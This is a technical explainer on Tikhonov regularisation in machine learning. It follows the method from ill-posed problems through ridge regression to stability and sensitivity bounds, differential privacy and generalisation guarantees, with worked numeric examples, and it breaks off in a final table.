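# Tikhonov Regularisation in Learning Algorithms: Stability, Privacy and Heuristic Use

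## What are Tikhonov regularisation, stability and differential privacy?

Tikhonov regularisation is a method for making the solution of a mathematical problem less sensitive to small changes in its data. In machine learning, it adds a multiple of the squared length of the model's parameter vector to the objective that the learning algorithm minimises. This term pulls the parameters towards zero. For a large class of problems, it also limits how far one training record can move the learned model, which links it to stability and differential privacy. A learning algorithm is stable if its results change little when one record changes. Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's record.

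### Empirical risk minimisation

Many learning algorithms work by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The analyst fixes a family of models, each with its own parameter vector w, and a loss function ℓ(w, z) that measures how badly the model w does on a record z. ERM picks the w with the smallest average loss on the n training records z₁, …, zₙ, which together form the training set S:

L_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ).

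The analyst wants to minimise the expected loss on new records from the same source, but the distribution of those records is unknown. ERM minimises the average loss on the sample instead, as van der Laan (2026) explains in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*. The excess risk is the learned model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any model in the family.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict a drug dose y from one measurement x, with both on a scale from −1 to 1. It uses the model y ≈ wx and the squared loss (wx − y)². Four patients have the records (x, y) = (0.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2). The w that minimises the total loss is Σxy/Σx² = 0.13/0.10 = 1.3. If the fourth patient is replaced by one with the same measurement but a dose of 1, the numerator rises to 0.29 and w rises to 2.9. Changing one patient more than doubles the coefficient because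 all the measurements are close to zero, which makes the denominator small.

Tikhonov regularisation changes the objective to

L_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w and the positive number λ is the regularisation strength. For the clinic the minimiser becomes Σxy/(Σx² + nλ/2). With λ = 0.05 the denominator doubles to 0.20, and the coefficients for the two versions of the data become 0.65 and 1.45. The jump halves, from 1.6 to 0.8. So does the original coefficient, however, and the model now fits its own four patients less well. Readers will meet the same term as ℓ₂-regularisation, weight decay or ridge, depending on the field, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes.

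### From ill-posed problems to ridge regression

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who was studying partial differential equations, set out what makes a problem well-posed. The modern version requires that a solution exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data. The third condition matters most for regularisation, but Benning and Burger (2018) point out in *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* that Hadamard did not clearly formulate it and that it became standard later.

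Ill-posed problems turn up when someone tries to recover a cause from its measured effect. A measuring device may blur an unknown function u into readings f, so that recovering u means solving the equation Au = f, where A describes the blurring. An arbitrarily small error in f can then produce an arbitrarily large error in u, as the engineering encyclopaedia Thermopedia explains. In 1943 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proved that small errors in the readings cause only small errors in the solution if the solution is known in advance to lie in a compact set (roughly, a "thin" one, such as the functions that a fixed number of bounded parameters can describe). The theorem did not show how to find the solution. Tikhonov published his regularisation method in papers of 1963, according to the Portuguese-language survey *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas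 inversos mal-postos* (2025).

In 1962, David Phillips proposed choosing the smoothest function that fits the readings to within the known noise level. Tikhonov's *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963) developed a more general approach, in which the solver keeps a "stabilising" quantity small while still fitting the data. When that quantity is the squared length of u, the problem is to minimise ½‖Au − f‖² + (α/2)‖u‖², which is the clinic's regularised objective in different notation.

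Statisticians arrived at the same formula through regression. If X is the table of predictors and y the list of outcomes, ordinary least squares gives the coefficients (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, showed that the expected squared distance between these estimates and the true coefficients is the noise variance σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Strongly correlated predictors make some eigenvalues small and the sum large. For two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so the expected squared error is about 100σ², compared with 2σ² for uncorrelated predictors.

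Their remedy was to add a small positive number k to the diagonal of XᵀX, which raises every eigenvalue by k. Hoerl had first suggested this in 1962 to control the "inflation and general instability" of least squares. In the two-predictor example, k = 0.1 cuts the variance of the estimates from about 100σ² to 1.3σ². It also biases them towards zero, and the squared bias can reach 0.83 times the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Ridge therefore has a lower expected squared error than least squares in this example at least whenever that squared length is below about 120σ². Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive k always gives a lower expected squared error than k = 0, though the right value depends on the unknown coefficients. For the average squared loss, k equals nλ/2, so the clinic was also using k = 0.1.

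### Convex, strongly convex and Lipschitz functions

Unlike ridge regression, most learning problems have no explicit formula for their solution, so the general theory relies on the shape of the loss as a function of w.

A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, for all u and v and every t between 0 and 1,

f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v).

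The squared loss of a linear model is convex in w, and so is the logistic loss used for yes/no predictions. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, but more than one w can attain it. If two columns of the clinic's table were identical, any split of the weight between them would fit equally well, and ERM would have a line of solutions.

Strong convexity rules this out. A function is λ-strongly convex if the inequality holds with room to spare:

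f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t f(u) + (1 − t) f(v) − (λ/2) t(1 − t)‖u − v‖².

Such a function curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) includes a lemma that f is λ-strongly convex exactly when it is the sum of a convex function and (λ/2)‖w‖². Adding Tikhonov's quadratic term to any convex average loss therefore makes the objective λ-strongly convex, which gives it a single minimiser. In the example with two identical columns, that minimiser is the even split. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (2026) states that moving a distance r from the minimiser raises the objective by at least (λ/2)r². For least squares without the quadratic term, the strong convexity constant is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the same eigenvalue that caused the problem in Hoerl and Kennard's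 analysis.

The Lipschitz condition limits steepness where strong convexity guarantees curvature. A function f is ρ-Lipschitz if

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ ρ‖u − v‖

for all u and v. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give |x| as an example with ρ = 1. The function x² is not Lipschitz on the whole real line, because it keeps getting steeper, but it is ρ-Lipschitz for |x| ≤ ρ/2. The squared loss in regression has the same defect, and the usual repair is to allow only parameter vectors of length at most R. If every x has length at most 1 and every y lies between −1 and 1, the squared loss is then (2R + 2)-Lipschitz in w.

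### Uniform stability and sensitivity

Two datasets are neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one record, as the clinic's two versions of its data do. A learning algorithm A turns each dataset S into a model A(S). There are two natural ways to measure how far apart A(S) and A(S′) can be when S and S′ are neighbours.

Uniform stability measures the change in loss. The algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every neighbouring pair and every possible record z,

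|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the notion for the removal of a record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a bound of β for removal gives a bound of 2β for replacement. Sensitivity measures the distance between the models themselves:

Δ = max ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖,

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring pairs.

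The clinic's models, 1.3 and 2.9, are 1.6 apart. Their losses are nearly equal on the first patient, with record (0.1, 0.2), at 0.0049 and 0.0081. On a new patient with record (1, 1), the losses are 0.09 and 3.61. Uniform stability has to bound the difference in loss for the worst such patient, while sensitivity depends only on the distance between the parameters. If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, sensitivity controls stability, because the loss on any record can change by at most ρΔ. Stability does not control sensitivity in the same way. When two columns are always identical, a model that puts all the weight on one column makes the same predictions as a model that puts it all on the other, even though their parameters are far apart.

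Both quantities are demanding because they are worst cases over all possible datasets, including ones nobody may ever collect. Without the quadratic term, the clinic's sensitivity is infinite. Suppose three patients have x = 0 and the fourth has the record (0.01, 1). The minimiser is then 100. Changing the fourth dose to −1 moves it to −100, and this gap grows without limit as the fourth measurement approaches 0. With λ = 0.05, the minimisers for the same two datasets are roughly 0.1 and −0.1.

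### Differential privacy

Differential privacy applies to randomised algorithms. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E].

The output therefore gives an observer only limited evidence about which of two records the dataset contained. With ε = 0.1, swapping one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11 per cent. With ε = 1 the probability can change by a factor of up to 2.7, and with ε = 5 by a factor of up to 148, which is a weak guarantee. Randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, meets the definition. Each respondent to a yes/no question answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Changing one person's true answer alters the probability of any reply by a factor of at most 3,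 so ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

The relaxed form, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a constant δ to the right-hand side, as in Boston University's *Lecture 2*. δ has to be very small, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

Ordinary ERM is not differentially private for any ε. It always returns 1.3 on one of the clinic's datasets and 2.9 on the other, so an outcome with probability one on the first has probability zero on the second. The standard method for making it private, due to Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, is to add random noise whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a vector of d parameters, *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2018) uses noise κ with probability density proportional to exp(−(ε/Δ)‖κ‖), where Δ is the sensitivity. The average length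 of this noise is dΔ/ε, so a model with ten parameters and a sensitivity of 0.01 needs noise of average length 1 at ε = 0.1 and 0.1 at ε = 1. Halving the sensitivity halves the noise, and if the sensitivity is infinite, no amount of noise is enough.

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) list post-processing immunity among the definition's basic properties. If M is ε-differentially private, then so is any computation on M's output that does not use the data again. This holds because, for any function g, the event that g(M(D)) lands in some set is also an event about M(D), which the inequality already covers. The clinic can round a private coefficient, turn it into a dosing table or feed it to another program without further privacy loss.

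### Required steps and heuristic steps

A proof requires a step of an algorithm if the proof uses a property that the step provides. Without the step, the proof fails, although its conclusion might still hold for some other reason. A step is heuristic if no theorem about privacy or accuracy relies on it. People include heuristic steps because experience or a rough argument suggests that they help, and they may help a great deal.

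The same operation can be required by a privacy proof in one algorithm and heuristic in another. If the clinic caps every recorded dose at 1 before fitting and uses that limit to calculate the sensitivity, the amount of noise depends on the limit, so the privacy proof requires the cap. If the clinic instead adds noise first and then caps the released coefficient at 1 because larger values look implausible, the cap is heuristic as far as privacy is concerned, because post-processing leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged.

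Wu and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2015, contrasted two uses of the quadratic term. Their method minimises the regularised average loss and adds noise to the solution. They call regularisation "crucial for our theoretical guarantee" because the quadratic term provides the stability from which they calculate the noise. The functional mechanism, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2012, instead adds noise to the coefficients of the objective. Wu and colleagues observe that regularisation there is "only used as a heuristic". Of the quadratic term's properties, their own proof needs only strong convexity, so any other strongly convex regulariser would also work, and a loss that is already strongly convex needs none.

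## Why does adding a quadratic term make the learned model stable?

Empirical risk minimisation without a quadratic term can be unstable however much data it has. Suppose a model has one parameter w between −1 and 1, every record z is either 1 or −1, and the loss is ℓ(w, z) = zw. The average loss is w times the average record. This is linear in w, so it is minimised at one end of the interval. Suppose there are 1001 records, of which 501 are 1 and 500 are −1. The average record is 1/1001, so the minimiser is w = −1. If one record changes from 1 to −1, the average becomes −1/1001 and the minimiser jumps to w = 1. The same can happen with any odd number of records.

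The jump is possible because the average loss is almost flat. Its highest and lowest values on the interval differ by only 0.002, so a tiny change in the data is enough to change which end has the lower loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general problem as a minimiser moving a long way along a "nearly flat valley" when one term of the average changes.

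Adding (λ/2)w² makes the objective mw + (λ/2)w², where m is the average record. Its minimiser is −m/λ, or the nearer end of the interval if −m/λ lies outside it. Changing one record changes m by at most 2/n, so the minimiser moves by at most 2/(λn). With n = 1001 and λ = 0.1, the two datasets above give minimisers of about −0.01 and 0.01, which are 0.02 apart instead of 2.

In this example, the regularised minimiser's average loss on the nearly balanced data is only about 0.001 above the best possible. When at least 55 per cent of the records agree, −m/λ falls outside the interval and the quadratic term does not change the answer. The original problem remains as unstable as before, though. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* makes the general point that a regularised solution can be stable for a fixed λ even when the unregularised problem is unstable.

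### The exchange proof

The same argument works for any loss that is convex and ρ-Lipschitz in w. Let S and S′ be neighbouring datasets that differ in one record, which is z in S and z′ in S′. Write F_S(w) = L_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² for the regularised objective, v for the minimiser of F_S and v′ for the minimiser of F_S′. The aim is to bound the distance r = ‖v − v′‖. Wu and colleagues give the following proof, and they credit its two lemmas to Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors.

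The two objectives share n − 1 losses and the whole quadratic term, so they differ only in the exchanged record:

F_S(w) = F_S′(w) + (1/n)[ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w, z′)].

Writing this equation for w = v′ and for w = v, and subtracting, gives

F_S(v′) − F_S(v) = [F_S′(v′) − F_S′(v)] + (1/n)[ℓ(v′, z) − ℓ(v, z)] + (1/n)[ℓ(v, z′) − ℓ(v′, z′)].

The first bracket on the right is zero or negative, because v′ minimises F_S′. Dropping it leaves an upper bound on F_S(v′) − F_S(v), which Wu and colleagues call the exchanging lemma. The Lipschitz condition then limits each of the two remaining brackets to ρr, so

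F_S(v′) − F_S(v) ≤ 2ρr/n.

The model learned from S′ is almost as good on S as the model learned from S. This doesn't guarantee that the two models are close, because distant models can be almost equally good when the objective is flat.

Strong convexity supplies the missing step. For any t between 0 and 1, the point (1 − t)v + tv′ lies between the two models, and F_S is at least as large there as at its minimiser v. The definition of strong convexity therefore gives

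F_S(v) ≤ (1 − t)F_S(v) + tF_S(v′) − (λ/2)t(1 − t)r².

Moving (1 − t)F_S(v) to the left, dividing by t and letting t shrink to 0 gives

(λ/2)r² ≤ F_S(v′) − F_S(v).

So the gap in the objective is at most 2ρr/n and at least (λ/2)r². The lower limit grows with the square of r and the upper limit only in proportion to r, so r cannot be large. Combining them gives

r ≤ 4ρ/(λn).

This holds for every neighbouring pair, so the sensitivity is at most 4ρ/(λn). In the opening example, ρ = 1 and the bound is 0.04, twice the actual movement.

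### The gradient proof and the factor of two

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, obtained the smaller bound 2ρ/(λn) by comparing gradients instead of objective values. When w is a single parameter, the slope of F_S is zero at the minimiser and rises at a rate of at least λ as w increases. Exchanging one record shifts the slope at any point by at most 2ρ/n, so the minimiser can move by at most 2ρ/(λn).

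For any number of parameters, let g = F_S′ − F_S be the difference between the two objectives. The quadratic term cancels, which leaves

g(w) = (1/n)[ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w, z)].

A differentiable ρ-Lipschitz loss has a gradient of length at most ρ, so the gradient of g has length at most 2ρ/n. Since the gradient of F_S′ is zero at v′, the gradient of F_S at v′ must be the exact opposite of the gradient of g, and its length is also at most 2ρ/n. The gradient of F_S at v is zero. For a λ-strongly convex function, the gradients at two points a distance r apart differ by at least λr. Hence λr ≤ 2ρ/n, and

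r ≤ 2ρ/(λn).

The factor of two comes from the bracket that the exchange proof throws away. That proof uses only the fact that F_S′(v′) − F_S′(v) is not positive. But F_S′ is strongly convex too, and v′ is its minimiser, so the bracket is at most −(λ/2)r². Keeping this term changes the final comparison to

(λ/2)r² ≤ 2ρr/n − (λ/2)r²,

which again gives r ≤ 2ρ/(λn). The exchange proof uses the curvature of one objective and ignores the curvature of the other. The gradient proof loses nothing here, because its inequality for gradients is the sum of two strong-convexity inequalities, one based at each minimiser. The difference matters in practice, since the noise that makes a model private is proportional to the sensitivity bound.

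No general proof can improve on 2ρ/(λn), because the example with records of 1 and −1 reaches it exactly. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, give an example that reaches only half of it, ρ/(λn). They count the quadratic term as part of each record's loss, so their ρ has to cover its slope as well. The bound can be far too pessimistic for particular losses. The paper also gives a squared-distance loss whose true sensitivity is at most a twentieth of the bound when the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another.

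Multiplying the sensitivity by ρ gives a uniform stability of 2ρ²/(λn), the constant that *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives from gradients. Constants from different sources are directly comparable only if the sources write the quadratic term the same way. The seminar notes *Regularization and Stability* also give 2ρ²/(λn), but their term is λ‖w‖² instead of (λ/2)‖w‖², which makes it 2λ-strongly convex. In the notation used here, their result is 4ρ²/(λn), the larger constant from the exchange proof.

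### Why the quadratic term must not depend on the data

Both proofs rely on the quadratic term being identical in the two objectives, so it adds curvature to each without adding to the difference between them. If the term changed with the data, it would add to the difference too.

Suppose the analyst wants to pull the parameters towards some starting guess w₀ instead of towards zero, and uses (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖². If the guess comes from a published study, the term still cancels and the bound is still 2ρ/(λn). If the analyst computes the guess from the same records, a neighbouring dataset may produce a different guess w₀′. The gradient of g then gains an extra part of length λ‖w₀ − w₀′‖, and the bound becomes

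r ≤ 2ρ/(λn) + ‖w₀ − w₀′‖.

When the guess moves, the model can move by the same amount. Choosing λ based on the records causes a similar problem.

### When the bound fails

The quadratic term does not make the learned model stable for every loss. Suppose the loss in the opening example were zw − w², which curves downwards. With λ = 0.1, the objective would be mw − 0.95w². Its minimiser would still be at one end of the interval, and changing one record could still move it from −1 to 1. Only a λ above 2 would outweigh the downward curve. The proofs usually require the loss to be convex for every possible record, because a dataset might consist of n copies of one record whose loss is not convex. Lowy and Razaviyayn make this point for strong convexity. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so these proofs do not cover them directly.

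The proofs need the losses to be Lipschitz as well as convex, because convexity alone does not guarantee stability. If someone enters the fourth dose in the clinic's data in the wrong units, as 1000 instead of 0.2, the regularised coefficient with λ = 0.05 goes from 0.65 to about 1000. The objective is strongly convex in both cases, but the slope of the squared loss grows with the recorded dose, so no fixed Lipschitz constant ρ covers all possible doses.

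The usual fix for squared loss is to bound the norms of x, y and w. With bounds of 1, 1 and R, the Lipschitz constant is 2R + 2, so the sensitivity is at most (4R + 4)/(λn). The exchange proof works unchanged on this restricted domain. The gradient proof needs a small adjustment, because the gradient may not be zero at a minimiser on the boundary.

For squared loss, the quadratic term limits R by itself. At w = 0 the objective is the average of y², which is at most 1. The minimiser's objective value can be no higher, so (λ/2)‖w‖² ≤ 1 and ‖w‖ ≤ √(2/λ). For the clinic's λ = 0.05, this gives R of about 6.3 and ρ of about 14.6. With four patients, the sensitivity bound is 146, which is useless because two models of length at most 6.3 are at most 12.7 apart. With 10,000 patients and the same λ, the bound falls to 0.06.

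The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n only if λ stays fixed as the dataset grows. If Hoerl and Kennard's constant k is fixed instead, then λ = 2k/n and the bound becomes ρ/k, which does not depend on n.

The stability bound also depends on averaging the losses. Some analysts instead minimise the largest loss on any record, for instance to protect the people a model serves worst. One record can then determine the whole objective, and for strongly convex losses Lowy and Razaviyayn can guarantee only a bound of 2ρ/λ. They also study "tilted" objectives, which give extra weight to records with large losses. A tilt of strength τ multiplies the bound for averages by at most e^(τB), where B is the width of the losses' range. For B = 1 and τ = 1, that factor is about 2.7.

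### Approximate solutions

Both proofs compare exact minimisers, but most training software stops at an approximate one. If the solver's answer has an objective value within α of the minimum, strong convexity implies that (λ/2) times the squared distance to the true minimiser is at most α, so the distance is at most √(2α/λ). The solver can be off by this much on both datasets, in opposite directions, so Lowy and Razaviyayn add 2√(2α/λ) to the sensitivity.

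The square root makes this addition large even when α is small. In the opening example, with n = 1001 and λ = 0.1, the sensitivity bound for exact minimisers is 0.02. A solver that stops within one ten-thousandth of the minimum raises the bound to 0.11, and one that stops within one millionth raises it to 0.029. To keep the addition no larger than the original bound, α must be at most ρ²/(2λn²), which is about 0.000005 here. Ten times as many records would require an α a hundred times smaller. An analyst who stops the solver early but uses the formula for exact minimisers therefore understates the sensitivity.

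### Other regularisers and other norms

Any λ-strongly convex regulariser that does not depend on the data gives the same bound. The lasso penalty κ‖w‖₁, which is κ times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, is not strongly convex because it has no curvature away from its sharp corner at zero. If 0.1|w| replaces the quadratic term in the opening example, the minimiser is 0 as long as the average record lies between −0.1 and 0.1. When 550 of the 1001 records are 1, the average is 99/1001 and the minimiser is 0. When 551 are 1, the average is 101/1001 and the minimiser jumps to −1. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the lasso penalty, which gives the elastic net, restores the bound of 2ρ/(λn).

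The bound holds under weaker conditions on the loss than the original gradient proof assumed. Chaudhuri and colleagues required a differentiable loss, which excludes the hinge loss that support vector machines use for classification, max(0, 1 − y w·x), because it has a corner at y w·x = 1. They replaced it with smooth approximations. The exchange proof needs no derivatives, even in the version that keeps both curvature terms, and Lowy and Razaviyayn prove the 2ρ/(λn) bound for non-smooth losses.

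So far the distance between models has been Euclidean. In some problems another measure fits the data better, such as the p-norm ‖w‖_p, the p-th root of the sum of |wᵢ|^p. For p above 2, any regulariser that stays within a constant range on the unit ball has a strong convexity constant of at most about 1/d^(1 − 2/p), which shrinks as the number of parameters d grows. With p = 4 and 10,000 parameters, the bound is about 1/100.

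Vary, Martínez-Rubio and Rebeschini (2024), in *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization*, avoid this loss by asking for a weaker kind of curvature, called uniform convexity. The objective must rise from its minimum at least in proportion to the p-th power of the distance, instead of the square. For p of 2 or more, a suitable multiple of ‖w‖_p^p has this property with a constant that does not depend on d. If μ is the strength of the regulariser, the exact minimisers for neighbouring datasets are at most

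(2pρ/(μn))^(1/(p − 1))

apart in the p-norm. For p = 2 this is 4ρ/(μn), the bound from the exchange proof, because their argument also uses the curvature of only one objective. For p = 4 the distance shrinks with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many records.

Their result also allows for approximate solutions. If the solver is accurate enough, its error on each of the two datasets is no larger than the bound for the exact minimisers, so the two outputs differ by at most three times that bound. Vary and colleagues use this to turn a standard optimisation method for smooth convex losses into a stable learning algorithm that converges nearly as fast. This answers a question that Attia and Koren left open in 2022 after solving the Euclidean case. The conversion requires knowing in advance a limit on how far the starting point is from the minimiser, and the method's output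 must stay within that distance.

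## How does that stability help a model predict new data?

A learning algorithm chooses parameters that fit its training records, so the average training loss usually makes a model look better than it is. The generalisation gap measures this as the expected loss on a new record minus the average training loss, L(A(S)) − L_S(A(S)). If no single record has much influence on the model, the model cannot fit any training record much better than it would fit a new one.

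### The gap and the effect of replacing one record

Suppose the n training records and one extra record z′ are independent draws from the same distribution. Let S′ be the training set S with its i-th record replaced by z′. For the model A(S), z′ is a new record, so the average of ℓ(A(S), z′) is the expected loss on new data. For the model A(S′), z′ is a training record. Since S′ has the same distribution as S, the average of ℓ(A(S′), z′) is the expected training loss, as long as the algorithm ignores the order of the records. Subtracting gives a lemma of Bousquet and Elisseeff:

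E[L(A(S)) − L_S(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S′), z′)].

The right-hand side compares two models from neighbouring datasets on the same record. Uniform stability means that their difference is at most β for every such pair, so the expected gap is also at most β. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) extends the bound to randomised algorithms and to a β that varies between datasets, where the expected gap is at most the average β.

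The earlier example, with records of 1 and −1 and the loss zw, illustrates the identity. If both kinds of record are equally likely, every w has an expected loss of 0 on new data. With 1001 records, plain ERM reaches an average training loss of about −0.025, so its expected gap is about 0.025. Replacing a record changes the ERM solution only if the other 1000 records split evenly, which has a probability of about 2.5 per cent, and the new record differs from the old one, which happens half the time. The loss on z′ then changes by 2, so the other side of the identity is also about 0.025 × ½ × 2 = 0.025.

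The worst-case uniform stability of plain ERM in this example is 2, so the bound it gives is 80 times the expected gap. With λ = 0.1, the expected gap falls to about 0.01, and the general bound 2ρ²/(λn) is 0.02.

### The trade-off between bias and stability

A model with a small gap can still predict badly. For example, an algorithm that returns w = 0 for every dataset has an expected gap of zero but may predict very badly. The quadratic term pulls the model toward w = 0, so it improves stability but can reduce accuracy.

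Let w* be the model with the lowest expected loss, and suppose its length is at most R. Let v be the minimiser of the regularised objective. Because v does at least as well as w* on that objective,

L_S(v) ≤ L_S(v) + (λ/2)‖v‖² ≤ L_S(w*) + (λ/2)‖w*‖².

The model w* does not depend on the sample, so the expected value of L_S(w*) is L(w*). The expected training loss of v is therefore at most L(w*) + λR²/2. Adding the bound on the gap gives

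E[L(v)] − L(w*) ≤ λR²/2 + 2ρ²/(λn).

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks. For ρ = R = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound takes these values:

| λ | Cost in accuracy, λR²/2 | Bound on the gap, 2ρ²/(λn) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

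The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at λ = 2ρ/(R√n), where it is 2ρR/√n. Halving this bound on the excess risk therefore takes four times as many records. Missing the best λ by a factor of two raises the bound by only 25 per cent, but missing it by a factor of ten makes the bound about five times as large. If λ stays fixed as the data grows, the bound never falls below λR²/2.

The rate 1/√n is the best possible for problems of this kind, up to constant and logarithmic factors, according to lower bounds by Levy and Duchi that Vary and colleagues cite. Vary and colleagues also bound the expected excess risk for approximate solvers. In the example with 10,000 records, a solver that gets within about 0.000004 of the minimum has an expected excess risk of at most 0.057, provided the unregularised minimiser also has length at most 1. If a p-norm with p above 2 replaces the Euclidean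 norm and there are more parameters than records, the best rate slows to n^(−1/p). With p = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as many records.

### A convex problem that plain ERM cannot learn

In ordinary classification and regression, plain ERM can learn any problem that some algorithm can learn. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, showed that this is not true in general, using a convex counterexample that was the first of its kind as far as they knew.

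A simplified version goes as follows. The parameter vector w has infinitely many coordinates and a length of at most 1. A record z is an infinite list of fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The loss is

ℓ(w, z) = √(Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ²) + 0.01 Σⱼ 2^(−j)(1 − wⱼ)².

The first part is the length of w, counting only the coordinates where zⱼ = 1. The second part is the same for every record and is slightly lower when coordinates are positive. The model w = 0 has a loss of 0.01 on every record.

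For any number n of records, some coordinate is 0 in all of them, because each coordinate has probability 2^(−n) of this and there are infinitely many coordinates. ERM can increase w along that coordinate without raising the first part of the training loss, and doing so lowers the second part. The minimiser therefore always has length exactly 1. On a new record, each coordinate of w is kept with probability ½, so the expected squared length of what remains is ½. A length between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so the expected loss is at least ½. The excess risk of plain ERM is at least 0.49 for every n.

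Regularised ERM does learn this problem. The loss is convex with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, and the bound 2ρR/√n does not depend on the number of parameters, so with 10,000 records the expected excess risk is at most about 0.02. With ten records, the first coordinate without a single 1 tends to appear around position 1,000, where the reward that misleads plain ERM is smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Any λ that a computer would normally use outweighs it.

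If the example had d coordinates instead of infinitely many, ERM would be likely to fail in this way only if d were around 2^n or more, which is above 10³⁰ for 100 records. The failure shows that convexity alone does not guarantee that ERM learns, but it does not suggest that a regression with 20 predictors is at risk.

### Learnability and stability

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used such examples to study what makes a problem learnable. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm's expected excess risk goes to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution of the records. They found that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable algorithm nearly minimises the average training loss, with an error that goes to zero as n grows. Regularised ERM with a shrinking λ is such an algorithm for convex Lipschitz problems.

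One direction follows from the trade-off above, because the excess risk is at most the gap plus the shortfall in training loss, and both terms go to zero.

Conversely, suppose some algorithm learns the problem. A new algorithm can draw about √n of the n training records at random, with repeats allowed, and run the old algorithm on them. The old algorithm works for every distribution, including the uniform distribution over the training set. Under that distribution the expected loss is the average training loss, so the new algorithm nearly minimises it. The new algorithm is also stable, because replacing one record matters only if that record is drawn, which has probability at most 1/√n. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one record changes the expected loss on any record by at most 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 records.

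The theorem guarantees that a learnable problem has some stable algorithm, though the one just described is wasteful because it ignores most of the data. The theorem does not imply that every successful algorithm is stable in the worst case. For example, plain ERM learns the one-parameter problem with records of 1 and −1, although its uniform stability is 2 for any odd n.

### Bounds that hold for most training sets

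So far the guarantees are averages over all the training sets that an analyst might have drawn. An analyst who has only one training set would like to know that the gap is small for that set, or at least for all but an unlucky fraction η of sets. (The letter δ usually plays this role in learning theory, but here it already belongs to differential privacy.)

Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the classical answer in 2002 for losses between 0 and M. Replacing one record changes the model's expected loss by at most β. It changes the average training loss by at most β + M/n, where M/n allows for the replaced record itself. The gap therefore changes by at most 2β + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that a quantity which depends only a little on each of many independent records is usually close to its average. With probability at least 1 − η,

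L(A(S)) − L_S(A(S)) ≤ β + (2nβ + M)√(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

Their own statement has 2β in place of β, because they define stability by removing a record.

If λ is fixed, β is proportional to 1/n and this bound shrinks like 1/√n. But the trade-off requires λ to shrink like 1/√n, and then β does too. The term 2nβ then grows like √n and cancels the improvement from more data. With ρ = R = M = 1, η = 0.05 and the best λ, the bound is about 2.5 for 10,000 records and still 2.4 for 100 million. Both values are useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

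In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), Feldman and Vondrák obtained the first bound that shrinks in this regime, though only like n^(−1/4). Their *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) came within logarithmic factors of 1/√n. In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2019), Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy found a much shorter proof and a slightly better bound. They write n times the gap, up to a small error, as a sum of n terms, one for each record, where changing any other record has little effect on that record's term. They then group the records into pairs, fours, eights and so on. Each of the log₂ n levels adds about the same amount, so the bound contains a factor of log n.

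They asked whether that factor was necessary. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that it is not. They pair each record with an independent copy, let coin flips choose between the two, and bound the whole sum at once instead of level by level. All five bounds contain a sampling term of order M√(log(1/η)/n). They differ in the term that depends on stability:

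| Result | Stability term, up to constants | Size when β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
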